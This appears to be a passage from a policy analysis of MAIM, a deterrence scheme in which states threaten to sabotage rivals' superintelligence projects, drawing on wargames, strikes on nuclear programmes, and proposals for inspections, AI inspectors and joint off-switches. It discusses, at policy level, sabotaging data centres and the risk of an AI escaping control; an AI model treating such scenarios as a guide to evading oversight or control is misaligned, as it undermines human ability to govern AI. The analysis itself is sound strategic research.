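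In AI Frontiers, Arnold describes a further spiral in which a state close to superintelligence might expect its rival to attack, and so decide to attack first. The rival would know this and want to attack even earlier.

Nuclear strategists worry about this kind of spiral because a first strike might destroy the weapons that the other side would use to retaliate. An attack on a rival's data centres would usually leave the rival able to retaliate with its missiles, its spies and most of its hackers. To protect its own project from retaliation, the first state would have to disable those forces too, which would mean a much larger war. It might still sabotage the rival's AI to avoid falling behind after both sides had suffered damage, but it would have less need to act within hours. The spiral would become more dangerous if AI systems in the same data centres came to run a country's cyber operations,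 because an attack on them could then disarm it.

### What players do in tabletop exercises

No state has openly faced the decision to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, so researchers have studied it in role-playing exercises. In the two that Abecassis describes, Superintelligence Rising and one based on AI 2027 (a fictional account of a rapid race to superintelligence), covert sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither, a pattern Abecassis calls stable. These results count against MAIM as a way to halt AI development. They also count against the prediction of a hair trigger, because the players absorbed repeated sabotage without going to war.

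A larger set of games had more violent results. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports on Intelligence Rising, which seems to be the first of Abecassis's two games under its usual name. Typically, four teams represent technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. A race usually develops between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers reported growing concern about this over the years.

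They based their lessons on 43 games and nearly 200 hours of play. They also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the situation less stable. Abecassis saw the same effects from sabotage, except for the instability.

Both accounts can be accurate, since someone who attends only some of the games may miss the rarer outcomes. If one game in twenty ended in a military attack, someone who watched ten would have a 60% chance of seeing no attack, and someone who watched 43 would still have an 11% chance. An outcome that is rare in the games could also be far too likely in reality.

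RAND's exercises on the American response to AGI are more informative about how leaders might judge the time they have. Predd and colleagues found that participants' recommendations depended on how long they thought the government had to act, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. People with the same information could therefore disagree about whether there was an emergency. A government might take stronger measures because advisers with a different definition had won the argument, without learning anything new about its rival.

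Exercises like these can't show how likely any of these outcomes is. An article in War on the Rocks from September 2026 reviews wargames that their designers describe as analytic, and finds that most have too few control runs and don't adequately account for errors or chance. Organisers usually run a game only a few times, and the players' backgrounds, the referees and the rules vary in ways nobody can fully control.

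Games about sabotaging AI have the additional weakness that a referee or a rule has to decide whether an attempt to disrupt a rival's training run works, and nobody knows the true odds. Sabotage will tend to cause only delay if the referee thinks that developers can always return to a saved copy, but it will tend to end the race if the referee thinks that a missile strike would set a country back for years. The finding that sabotage slows projects without stopping them may therefore reflect the referees' assumptions as much as the players' decisions.

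The players' own choices are better evidence, though still weak. People playing a government that is falling behind do consider sabotage, and sometimes force, without being told to follow MAIM. But a real leader who orders a strike on a nuclear power may be killed in the response, and would probably demand much stronger evidence than a player who risks nothing and has to finish the game by the end of the afternoon.

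## What attacks on nuclear programmes led to

Nobody has yet attacked a frontier AI project to stop it, so both sides of the debate argue from attacks on nuclear programmes. Hendrycks and colleagues offer Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as a model for covert sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's programme. Critics can cite Iran as a state that hardened its programme against attack. The useful cases are Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, Stuxnet, and the 2025 American bombing of Fordow, an Iranian plant under a mountain.

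A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which countries usually make with centrifuges. Reactors are hard to hide, but centrifuges fit in an ordinary hall or a tunnel. Iraq, Syria and Iran had all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the sites a country declares.

### Iraq before and after 1981

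On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it had started to operate. Saboteurs had damaged the reactor's core in France in April 1979, which delayed delivery by two years, according to Time's *Attack*. The Egyptian-born head of the programme was murdered in Paris in June 1980, and Iran bombed the site later that year. Despite these warnings, Iraq had carried on in the open, except that it had shut inspectors out for a few months after the Iranian raid, saying that the building was unsafe.

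*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) describes how Israel's bombing of the Osiraq reactor drove Iraq's nuclear programme into hiding. Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was gone while Iraq worked elsewhere. The Soviet intelligence service taught Iraqi officials to disguise and disperse their facilities and to design buildings that they could quickly repair after an attack.

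Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures come from Jafar's memoir and from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whom several people familiar with the programme accuse of lying or exaggerating. Other accounts give smaller numbers. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's figure of 5,000 people, and Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money. The programme clearly grew, but how much of the growth came soon after the bombing is uncertain. Iraq also began a crash programme in 1990, after it invaded Kuwait.

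The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) attributes the end of Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms to both the raid and Iraq's war with Iran, which lasted from 1980 to 1988. As early as August 1981, the US State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had temporarily set back Iraqi research but might have increased Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons.

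Historians disagree about what Iraq was doing before the raid. Reiter, relying on Hamza, writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses newer Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack triggered a new covert weapons programme. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, published in The National Interest, summarises Braut-Hegghammer's research and describes political support for a weapon before the attack as "inconsistent at best". The bombing therefore either created a secret weapons programme or moved an existing one out of sight and enlarged it.

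Whether Israel gained time is more disputed. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the strike Reiter considers the best argued, says that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which it never mastered. The strength of his argument depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have produced.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to produce 5 kg |
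|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| French estimate | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli estimate | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 2 to 3 months |

Five kilograms of plutonium is enough only for a sophisticated bomb that Iraq may not have been able to design. Iraq would also have had to hide the diversion of plutonium from IAEA inspectors and from the French technicians who were continuously at the reactor. Reiter calculates that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as anyone noticed.

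Without the bombing, Iraq would probably have run the reactor under inspection for some years and learned from it. It might then have started a secret programme anyway. Reiter accepts this but thinks the bombing made the secret programme start sooner.

Iraq's experience supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that evasion uses up resources. Braut-Hegghammer finds gross inefficiencies in the secret programme, which by August 1990 had only one working centrifuge of a planned 1,000. Jafar expected all 1,000 to be ready by 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimates that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

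Iraq nevertheless succeeded in hiding its programme. Woodward writes that Israeli intelligence was convinced the 1981 strike had ended it. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) reports that the United States and its allies had limited success when they bombed Iraq's nuclear plants in 1991, because they did not know which plants Iraq had or where they were. The programme ended because Iraq lost the war and had to admit inspectors with far greater powers.

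### Syria after 2007

Days after the Osirak raid, Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin declared that Israel would not let any enemy develop nuclear weapons (Berenji, 2025, *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability*). This was a public, standing threat of preventive attack, much like the threat states would make under MAIM.

Despite the threat of an Israeli strike, Syria built a reactor in its eastern desert, apparently with North Korean help and inside a building that disguised its purpose. Fear of a strike was an obvious reason for the disguise. But Syria would probably have hidden the reactor even without that threat, because the NPT required it to declare the site, and inspectors would then have wanted to know what it was for.

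Israel found the reactor Syria was building and destroyed it in September 2007. Syria cleared away the wreckage, put up a new building on the site and denied there had been a reactor. This hid evidence of the old project, and as far as anyone knows Syria did not start another. Without the attack, Syria would probably have finished the reactor and begun producing plutonium. This is the best example of an attack that stopped a project without causing more evasion.

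Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that Syria had concentrated its programme in one place and depended on foreign help. In a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that states with small programmes are the most likely to give up after an attack, because rebuilding seems too expensive and suppliers may be hard to find. States with advanced programmes have the skills to rebuild quickly, and they have influential people who want to protect what the country has already invested. Syria was also in civil war from 2011, so nobody can tell whether it would have tried again in peacetime.

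On this hypothesis, the United States and China would be least like Syria. Both have thousands of experienced researchers and large companies with a stake in AI, and a strike on a few data centres would leave most of that intact.

### Stuxnet and the explosion of 2020

Stuxnet seems to have disabled about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, in late 2009 and early 2010. This is consistent with the 11% that Abecassis cites. Iran replaced the disabled centrifuges within months, while IAEA cameras were recording, and its monthly output of enriched uranium rose during 2010. Estimates of the total delay range from almost nothing to about two years.

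Nobody threatened to release Stuxnet beforehand, so the case doesn't show what effect a threat would have had. The attack itself led to little visible evasion. Iran presumably improved its computer security, but it kept Natanz open to inspectors and went on expanding it, as it probably would have done anyway. It had already started work at Fordow before Stuxnet did most of its damage.

One reason may be that Iran did not at first know it was under attack. Engineers who blame faulty equipment have no reason to move a plant underground. This favours quiet sabotage as a way to delay a project without making it harder to attack.

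Iran reacted differently to sabotage that it recognised. In July 2020, an explosion at Natanz set its nuclear programme back by at least a year, according to experts cited in The Citizen's *From Osirak to Natanz*. Iranian officials called it sabotage. Two months later, Iran announced that it was building a replacement for the ruined centrifuge assembly hall, this time inside the mountains near Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes continuing work at the tunnel complex there, known as Pickaxe Mountain, and identifies it as a possible site for rebuilding the whole centrifuge programme.

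Without the explosion, Iran would probably have kept using its above-ground hall, which was only two years old. Instead, it blamed sabotage and moved the work underground, which is close to what MAIM's critics predict for covert attacks.

### Fordow and the threat of bombing

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow is the clearest case of threats leading a state to protect its nuclear programme without an attack. Iran told the IAEA in October 2009 that growing threats of military action had led it to prepare protected sites, and that it had chosen Fordow for enrichment in the second half of 2007 as a backup for Natanz. Nobody had bombed an Iranian enrichment plant by then. Satellite images suggest that construction at Fordow had resumed by 2006, so Iran may have made the decision earlier than it admitted. Reiter's article shows that the United States and Israel were already considering military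 action by late 2004.

Iran's explanation probably accounts for the plant's hardening better than for its secrecy. Iran needed an excuse for keeping the plant secret until September 2009, and Western governments suspected that it wanted a place to make weapons material unobserved. It had also hidden Natanz until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, so it might well have built a second secret plant without any threat of attack. But it would then have had much less reason to put that plant inside a mountain.

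The move into the mountain then increased the pressure to attack. In April 2012, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* noted that speculation about an Israeli strike had intensified as Iran prepared to move enrichment into the bunker. Israel did not strike that year. The hardening and the increased pressure both fit the earlier example of a rival hardening its site, where the temptation to attack is strongest before the work is finished.

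When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Fordow reportedly escaped the first day's strikes. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2025) explained that deeply buried facilities required American munitions. On the night of 21 June, American B-2 bombers dropped the heaviest conventional bunker-busting bombs in existence, according to the BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War*. Hardening had protected the plant from Israel but not from the United States, whose attack was more violent than Israel could have managed alone.

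### What inspectors could see after June 2025

Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports a think tank's estimate that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The strikes also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on the day the attacks began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. ThePrint reported in February 2026 that this would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Since the attacks, the IAEA has been unable to say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is.

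Iran began some of its hiding before the first bomb fell, in response to the threat of attack. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that, as the strikes started, Iran told the IAEA it had already taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and material. The IAEA lost most of its access after the attack. It withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

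An enrichment plant at Isfahan gives an unusually good idea of what would have happened without the strikes on Iran. Iran declared the new plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 17 months later, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Without the strikes, inspectors would probably have seen it in June 2025.

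Access to other sites also points to the bombing as a cause. By February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into facilities that were not hit in the June 2025 strikes, but not into the bombed ones, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify*. Iran wrote to the IAEA that month that past attacks and "the continuation of threats" made normal inspections impracticable. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. In early June, the IAEA reported that the Bushehr nuclear power station was the only declared facility it had been able to inspect since those attacks.

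Iran was restricting inspections well before anyone bombed it. In February 2021, it stopped giving inspectors access to its centrifuge workshops and early notice of new facilities. This followed the explosion at Natanz and the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, but also the United States' decision to abandon the 2015 nuclear agreement and reimpose sanctions. Iran also uses access as a bargaining tool. It agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025 and cancelled them on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information.

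Iran's secrecy does not prove that it is rebuilding. INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, reported in December 2025 that the IAEA had found no satellite evidence of renewed enrichment. Inspectors later saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not tell what it was for. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA board meeting in November 2026. According to Iran International, the analyst Michael Eisenstadt thinks the strikes could strengthen Iranians who want a bomb but could also make it more attractive to keep the option open without building one.

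The loss of information matters to a state threatening Iran even if Iran has done nothing since. Before June 2025, that state could base its decisions on inspectors' measurements. Now it has to rely on satellite images, spies and guesswork, and it has already bombed Iran a second time.

### Too few cases for a rule

Bombing led to more hiding in Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025, but not, as far as anyone knows, in Syria. Stuxnet did not visibly lead to it either. Two out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, even if the cases were independent and randomly chosen. They are not independent, because two involve Iran and Israel carried out or helped with all four attacks. Later targets also learned from earlier attacks. Reiter writes that Iraq, Iran and North Korea all dispersed and concealed their facilities after 1981.

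Adding more cases helps little, because nearly all of them took place during wars, when it is hard to separate a government's response to losing a reactor from its response to the rest of the war. Fuhrmann and Kreps looked for every strike on nuclear facilities since 1941 and, as of 2012, found only two in peacetime, against Iraq and Syria.

The attackers also chose their targets. Israel could destroy the Iraqi and Syrian reactors because each country had put its most important equipment in one place. A state that hid or scattered its programme well enough might never appear on a list of attacks, so the record probably underestimates how often threats lead to evasion. The record also leaves out states that never started a programme because they feared an attack, and those cases would be evidence for deterrence.

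States often hide nuclear weapons programmes even when nobody threatens to bomb them, because the NPT bars nearly all its members from having such weapons. That makes it hard to tell how much extra secrecy a threat causes. No treaty forbids advanced AI, and companies advertise their data centres. A threat of sabotage could change behaviour more than it did in the nuclear cases, because AI projects start out more open.

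### Uranium keeps, chips age

Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges. Even at 300 watts each, a high estimate, they would use 0.9 megawatts, less than a thousandth of the power used by the largest AI site. A state that copied Fordow could hide or bury only a tiny AI cluster, so in this respect the nuclear cases make evasion look easier than it would be for AI.

Hidden chips also lose their usefulness faster than hidden uranium. Enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely, so Iran can leave a stockpile in a tunnel and decide later what to do with it. If the largest AI sites kept growing at their recent pace, a hidden cluster that matched the largest site today would be about one-eleventh the size of the largest site in two years. A state that stored its chips during a crisis would therefore have fallen behind by the time it used them again.

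Model weights are easier to hide than uranium, since they fit on a few drives and leave no radioactive traces. They lose value as better models appear, but a state restarting a project after sabotage would need them for only a few months.

The faster pace of AI makes each successful act of sabotage more valuable. Iraq still had no bomb ten years after Osirak, and a delay of a few months would hardly have mattered to Israel. In AI, a few months might let a rival catch up. But a hidden AI project would need to stay hidden for much less time. Israel found the Syrian reactor only after several years of construction, and Fordow stayed out of public view for at least two years after Iran assigned it to enrichment, although Western intelligence agencies learned of it earlier. Both discoveries came before the sites began operating. An intelligence recursion lasting a year could be over in the time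 it took to find either site.

Unlike Osirak and the Syrian reactor, AI projects are also commercially valuable. An American or Chinese company whose data centre burned down would want to rebuild it even if the government had given up on superintelligence. The threatening state would then see new construction and have to guess whether its rival was defying the warning or just restoring an ordinary business. Commerce discourages complete secrecy, however, because a company can't easily sell a service while hiding that it exists.

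### Targets that can strike back

None of the states in these four cases had nuclear weapons. According to Braut-Hegghammer's brief, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but did not. China and the United States can now both retaliate against an attack on their data centres with far more force than Iraq or Syria ever had. The bombings of Osirak, Syria's reactor and Fordow are therefore a poor guide to how often AI powers would bomb one another, though they do show how a state may respond to being bombed.

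A country whose AI project was attacked might also have different motives from Iraq's. After the Osirak raid, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. A country with nuclear missiles already has a deterrent, so a strike on its data centres would give it less reason to seek superintelligence for protection than the raid gave Iraq to seek a bomb. That would change if it believed a rival's AI might soon make its missiles useless, which is the fear behind MAIM.

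Iran had tried to gain some protection by staying close to a bomb without building one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) explains that this position can deter enemies, who fear that an attack would prompt the state to finish the bomb, but can also provoke a preventive strike. A state on the verge of a recursion would face the same danger. It could also cross the threshold much faster than Iran, perhaps by reassigning chips it already owned, so its rivals would be less confident that they could safely wait.

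Nuclear-armed states have strong reasons to avoid missile strikes, so they would be more likely to use covert sabotage, for which Stuxnet is the closer precedent. But MAIM's supporters want sabotage to warn the victim as well as delay it. A state that understood the warning would be closer to Iran's position after the 2020 explosion, when Iran began building inside a mountain.

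## Keeping projects exposed by agreement, or protecting them

The main proposals for making the AI rivalry safer give opposite advice about secrecy, bunkers and where to build data centres. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that introduced MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), proposes that states agree to keep their AI projects visible and open to sabotage, so that none can safely bid for dominance. Critics, several of them at RAND, want states to protect the projects so that there is nothing to gain by attacking them.

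### The missile defence treaty as a model

Hendrycks and colleagues take their model from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Both had been developing interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. A country that expected its interceptors to block most of the retaliation might risk striking first, so its rival would have to build more missiles or attack before the defence was ready. The two governments therefore agreed to remain vulnerable. The treaty let each side defend two areas, and a later amendment cut this to one, with at most 100 interceptors, which might have stopped a handful of missiles but not a superpower's arsenal.

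A data centre that rivals cannot damage is MAIM's equivalent of a missile defence. Hendrycks and colleagues think building one would be prohibitively expensive, but they worry that even a rumour of an attempt could frighten a rival, so they want formal understandings not to try. Since the attacks of 2026, few data centre owners, particularly in the Gulf, would accept a complete ban on protection. States could compromise by allowing defences against drones and arsonists but forbidding deep bunkers, much as the ABM Treaty allowed a missile defence too small to stop a full-scale attack.

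Satellites could help enforce such a deal. The radars that guide interceptors are huge and take years to build. In 1983 American satellites spotted one that the Soviet Union was building illegally near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. A giant underground data centre would also be easy to spot, but better software security would not. An agreement might therefore keep AI projects exposed to missiles while they became steadily harder to sabotage covertly, the opposite of what MAIM's supporters want.

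The two cases also differ in what they leave exposed. The ABM Treaty left cities open to attack, but both sides kept their missiles protected, which preserved their ability to retaliate and so discouraged a first strike. MAIM would leave the AI projects exposed. Protecting a project would be as harmless as protecting a missile if the project gave its owner no way to disarm a rival. But Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a project could produce an effective missile defence or a way to track submarines, in which case protecting it would be as destabilising as the defences the treaty limited.

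### Remote sites, inspections and joint off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The lower death toll might also make an attack easier for a government to order. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, mentions the opposite approach, in which a state makes an attack seem more likely to escalate by putting likely targets near civilians, who would then serve as a shield.

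Inspections would show which sites are running ordinary services, and so spare them from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to confirm that nobody was hiding missile deployments. Flights would reveal little about what a data centre is running, so inspectors would have to examine its software, and a human inspector might learn how to copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose sending AI inspectors, which could read the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating a forbidden model.

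Both sides would have to trust the AI inspector. The host would worry that it might leak secrets, while the visitors would worry that the host had tampered with it or shown it false records. The two sides could reduce these worries by building the inspector together and running it on computers that both had examined.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that a more basic obstacle is that AI's military and civilian uses are so intertwined, and look so alike, that checking an agreement would require access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This would not identify an intelligence recursion, because a commercial laboratory could run a fleet of AI systems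 doing AI research without any military system.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest joint off-switches, so that states could stop dangerous projects together instead of sabotaging them. How well these worked would depend on who could use them. Suppose each of two governments has a 5% chance per year of wrongly deciding that a project should stop. If either can stop it alone, the chance of a mistaken shutdown is almost 10% a year. If both have to agree and their errors are independent, the chance is only 0.25%, but a government running a reckless project could refuse to shut it down.

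### Can a threat produce transparency?

Abecassis objects that the threat of sabotage depends on the transparency it is supposed to produce. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can start with the spies and hackers they already have, and that the fear of sabotage then gives both sides a reason to prefer inspections. They doubt that governments would hurry to adopt verification without such a reason.

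Partial knowledge could be enough to start the process. Suppose a state knows of ten large data centres in a rival country and believes that one of them houses a dangerous project, but can't tell which. In the earlier example, covert sabotage of an exposed site was worthwhile once the chance that it was dangerous passed 12.5%. Here the chance is 10% for each site, so the state leaves all ten alone. If the owners of three harmless sites admit inspectors, the chance for each of the other seven rises to about 14%, and all seven become targets. The owners of the remaining harmless sites then have a strong reason to admit inspectors too, and eventually only the dangerous project refuses.

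The threat has produced transparency, but only by putting six harmless sites in danger. The process also works only for sites that the threatening state has found, and only if their owners trust that state not to use the inspectors' findings to plan an attack. Iran's behaviour is discouraging, since it cited continuing threats as a reason for keeping inspectors out after the attacks of June 2025.

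The Cold War is a better precedent for transparency growing out of deterrence, but that transparency took decades to develop, and an intelligence recursion might last only months. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the superpowers signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, and they did not start inspecting each other's missile bases until 1988.

### Red lines at chips and data centres

An earlier red line, which Abecassis would put at chip production or the concentration of compute, would avoid much of this difficulty because the threatening state would have far more time to confirm a breach before a recursion became possible. It would also change the aim, since Abecassis wants deterrence to prevent advanced AI development altogether, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to steady it. They hope the standoff will eventually give way to a slow recursion under international supervision,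 with an agreement to share the benefits.

The line's effects depend on what it limits. A limit on compute at each site would encourage companies to spread their chips over many sites, which would make their projects harder to sabotage. A limit on a country's total compute would not have this effect, but rivals would need to count its chips as well as watch its largest buildings. A limit on manufacturing would be the easiest to monitor, because few factories can make the best chips. But Western countries depend on Taiwan for these chips, so a Chinese threat against chip production would be hard to distinguish from a threat against Taiwan.

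Advanced chips also support medicine, science and business, and Abecassis accepts that an early red line would delay some of AI's benefits. The loss has grown since the essay appeared in April 2025, because companies have built much larger data centres. A limit at today's size might leave the biggest companies with enough compute for a recursion, while a lower one would force them to dismantle equipment they already use. Better algorithms would also make any fixed limit less safe over time. Abecassis suggests studying how to combine threats with rewards and credible promises to share AI's benefits, which could partly compensate countries for what they gave up.

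### Verification tools in 2026

By 2026, researchers were much better at tracing chips and watching construction than at telling what a finished data centre was doing. Their work would therefore be more useful for enforcing an early red line than one drawn at an intelligence recursion. Cameras and power meters inside a declared site could help show what it was doing, but inspectors could install them only with the host's consent.

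AI inspectors were the least developed tool when MAIM's supporters and critics last debated them. In August 2025, Arnold complained in AI Frontiers that such inspectors did not yet exist. A month later, Hendrycks and Khoja called the research on verification early but promising.

METR had trouble measuring how much AI sped up research at Anthropic, which suggests that human inspectors would struggle too, even with their host's help. Checking whether thousands of AI systems are doing research at a site may be easier than measuring the speed-up, but a hostile government would be far less helpful than Anthropic was.

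### Mazarr's plan to protect projects

Mazarr objects that MAIM makes striking first a policy, and wants to restore the Cold War condition in which neither side could strike first and escape retaliation. Mazarr concedes that both superpowers explored weapons and doctrines for a first strike, but holds that their senior leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile. AI rivals would be similarly safe if no attacker could expect to escape retaliation.

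Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

- **Restraint:** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development.
- **Intelligence:** The United States learns as much as it can about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and watches for misuse and loss of control.
- **Investment:** It keeps developing and using AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
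- **Resilience:** It hides, disperses, hardens and defends parts of its AI industry, and prepares its infrastructure and population to cope with disruption.

The promises and the protection support each other. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. But a state with a well-protected project would lose less if its rival broke its promise, so it could more safely keep its own promise. Mazarr also wants the United States to use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that rivals have less reason to fear being subjugated and to attack because of that fear.

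If both countries adopted the whole plan, each would try to learn as much as possible about the other's AI while hiding its own. The better they hid it, the less each would know about the other's, and Mazarr relies on good intelligence to keep fears from escalating. Hardening and spare capacity do not have this drawback, because a site can be both visible and well protected.

### Riding out the transition

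Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience in their "AGI Rideout" strategy, which draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Besides protecting its AI industry, the United States would develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. Protecting the industry does not address the threat from a rival that gets ahead. A country that could counter new weapons quickly would have less to fear from a rival's lead, and so less reason to attack.

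The strategy depends on countermeasures keeping up with new weapons. Suppose each weapon takes a year to counter. If the rival introduces one every two years, the defender is exposed half the time, and if it introduces one every six months, the defender always faces two weapons it cannot yet counter. An unsigned blog review of the strategy, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), similarly objects that nuclear weapons don't improve themselves but AI might, in which case riding out the transition could merely postpone defeat.

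### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues groups the ways to prevent an attack on an AI project into three approaches, each with its own weakness.

| Approach | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Hardening, concealment, spare capacity, destroying the attacker's weapons first | The state pays in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected |
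| Threaten and respond | Retaliation that goes beyond the attacker's AI industry | Rivals may not believe the threat, especially if an attack is small or covert |
| Reassure and reward | Joint research, sharing technology, openness, deliberate vulnerability | Reputations change slowly, and states can break promises |

Protection does little to deter cheap attacks. Suppose that stopping a project is worth 100 to an attacker. A missile strike that costs the attacker 50 is worthwhile only if its chance of success is more than 50%, so defences that cut that chance from 80% to 40% would deter it. But a cyberattack that costs 1 is worth trying even with a 2% chance of success.

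Retaliation in kind may not deter much either. A state that is behind in the race has less AI to lose, and might be glad to have both sides' data centres destroyed. To deter it, its intended victim would have to threaten something worse, and that threat would be harder to believe.

MAIM's proposal to leave projects exposed is a form of reassurance. Mueller points out that it would reassure rivals only if they believed they could do enough damage. Making American AI that vulnerable would be difficult because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts, and is mostly privately owned. A government also has to decide whether to put deterrence or reassurance first, since it "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure".

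Some measures are compatible with either leaving projects exposed or protecting them. Mueller recommends better methods for identifying attackers and talks between the United States and China about shared risks. The leading country should also avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its military power. That would be hard for the American government to arrange, because companies looking for investors have an incentive to exaggerate.

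### Retaliation as a form of protection

Wildeford and Delaney outline a harsher option, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, make their progress difficult for rivals to judge, and commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who sabotaged them. They call this risky but say it would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory. They don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without well-coordinated red lines. The reader who defended MAIM in the comments called such threats of retaliation "effective hardening", because they could protect a data centre without physical fortification, but also considered them destabilising.

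Mueller's analysis suggests that these threats would work best against missile strikes. Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation would make a government hesitate to bomb American data centres. Few would believe that the United States would start a major war over a corrupted training run, particularly if it could not prove who was responsible.

A country might not even know whether its project had been sabotaged because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, the results of training are hard to predict even without bugs. A commitment to retaliate that was strict enough to deter covert sabotage could therefore start a war over a software fault. This option also lacks Mazarr's promises of restraint, so rivals would see a country protecting what might be a bid for dominance, and might attack before the protection was ready.

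### If the protected project is reckless

Protection shields reckless projects as well as careful ones. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of their AI if the alternative seemed to be defeat. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than three chances in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. If two protected projects each had a 10% risk of escaping control, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one escape would be 19%. Neither country could do much about the other's project except try to persuade the other to stop, and under Mazarr's plan both would have promised not to use force.

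Mazarr's resilience programme includes work on keeping AI under control. Better defences would limit the damage from an AI that attacked a power grid or helped terrorists, but they might not be enough against a superintelligence. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable against well-organised nuclear forces. This is a good reason to think that a country could still deter a rival government that had superintelligence. It is less reassuring if nobody controls the AI, because nuclear threats might not deter the AI itself.

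Leaving projects exposed has its own dangers. Sabotage might only delay a reckless project, whose owner might then hurry to make up the lost time. An attack on a harmless project could also lead to a war between nuclear powers. The choice between exposure and protection therefore depends partly on whether one fears war more than a superintelligence that escapes control or that its owner uses to dominate everyone else.

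Suppose that keeping projects exposed carries a 10% risk of war and a 5% risk of an unchecked superintelligence. Protecting them cuts the risk of war to 3% but, if AI brings a sudden and decisive advantage, raises the risk of an unchecked superintelligence to 15%. Compared with protection, exposure then adds seven percentage points to the risk of war and takes ten off the risk of an unchecked superintelligence. It is the better choice if an unchecked superintelligence would be more than 0.7 times as bad as war.

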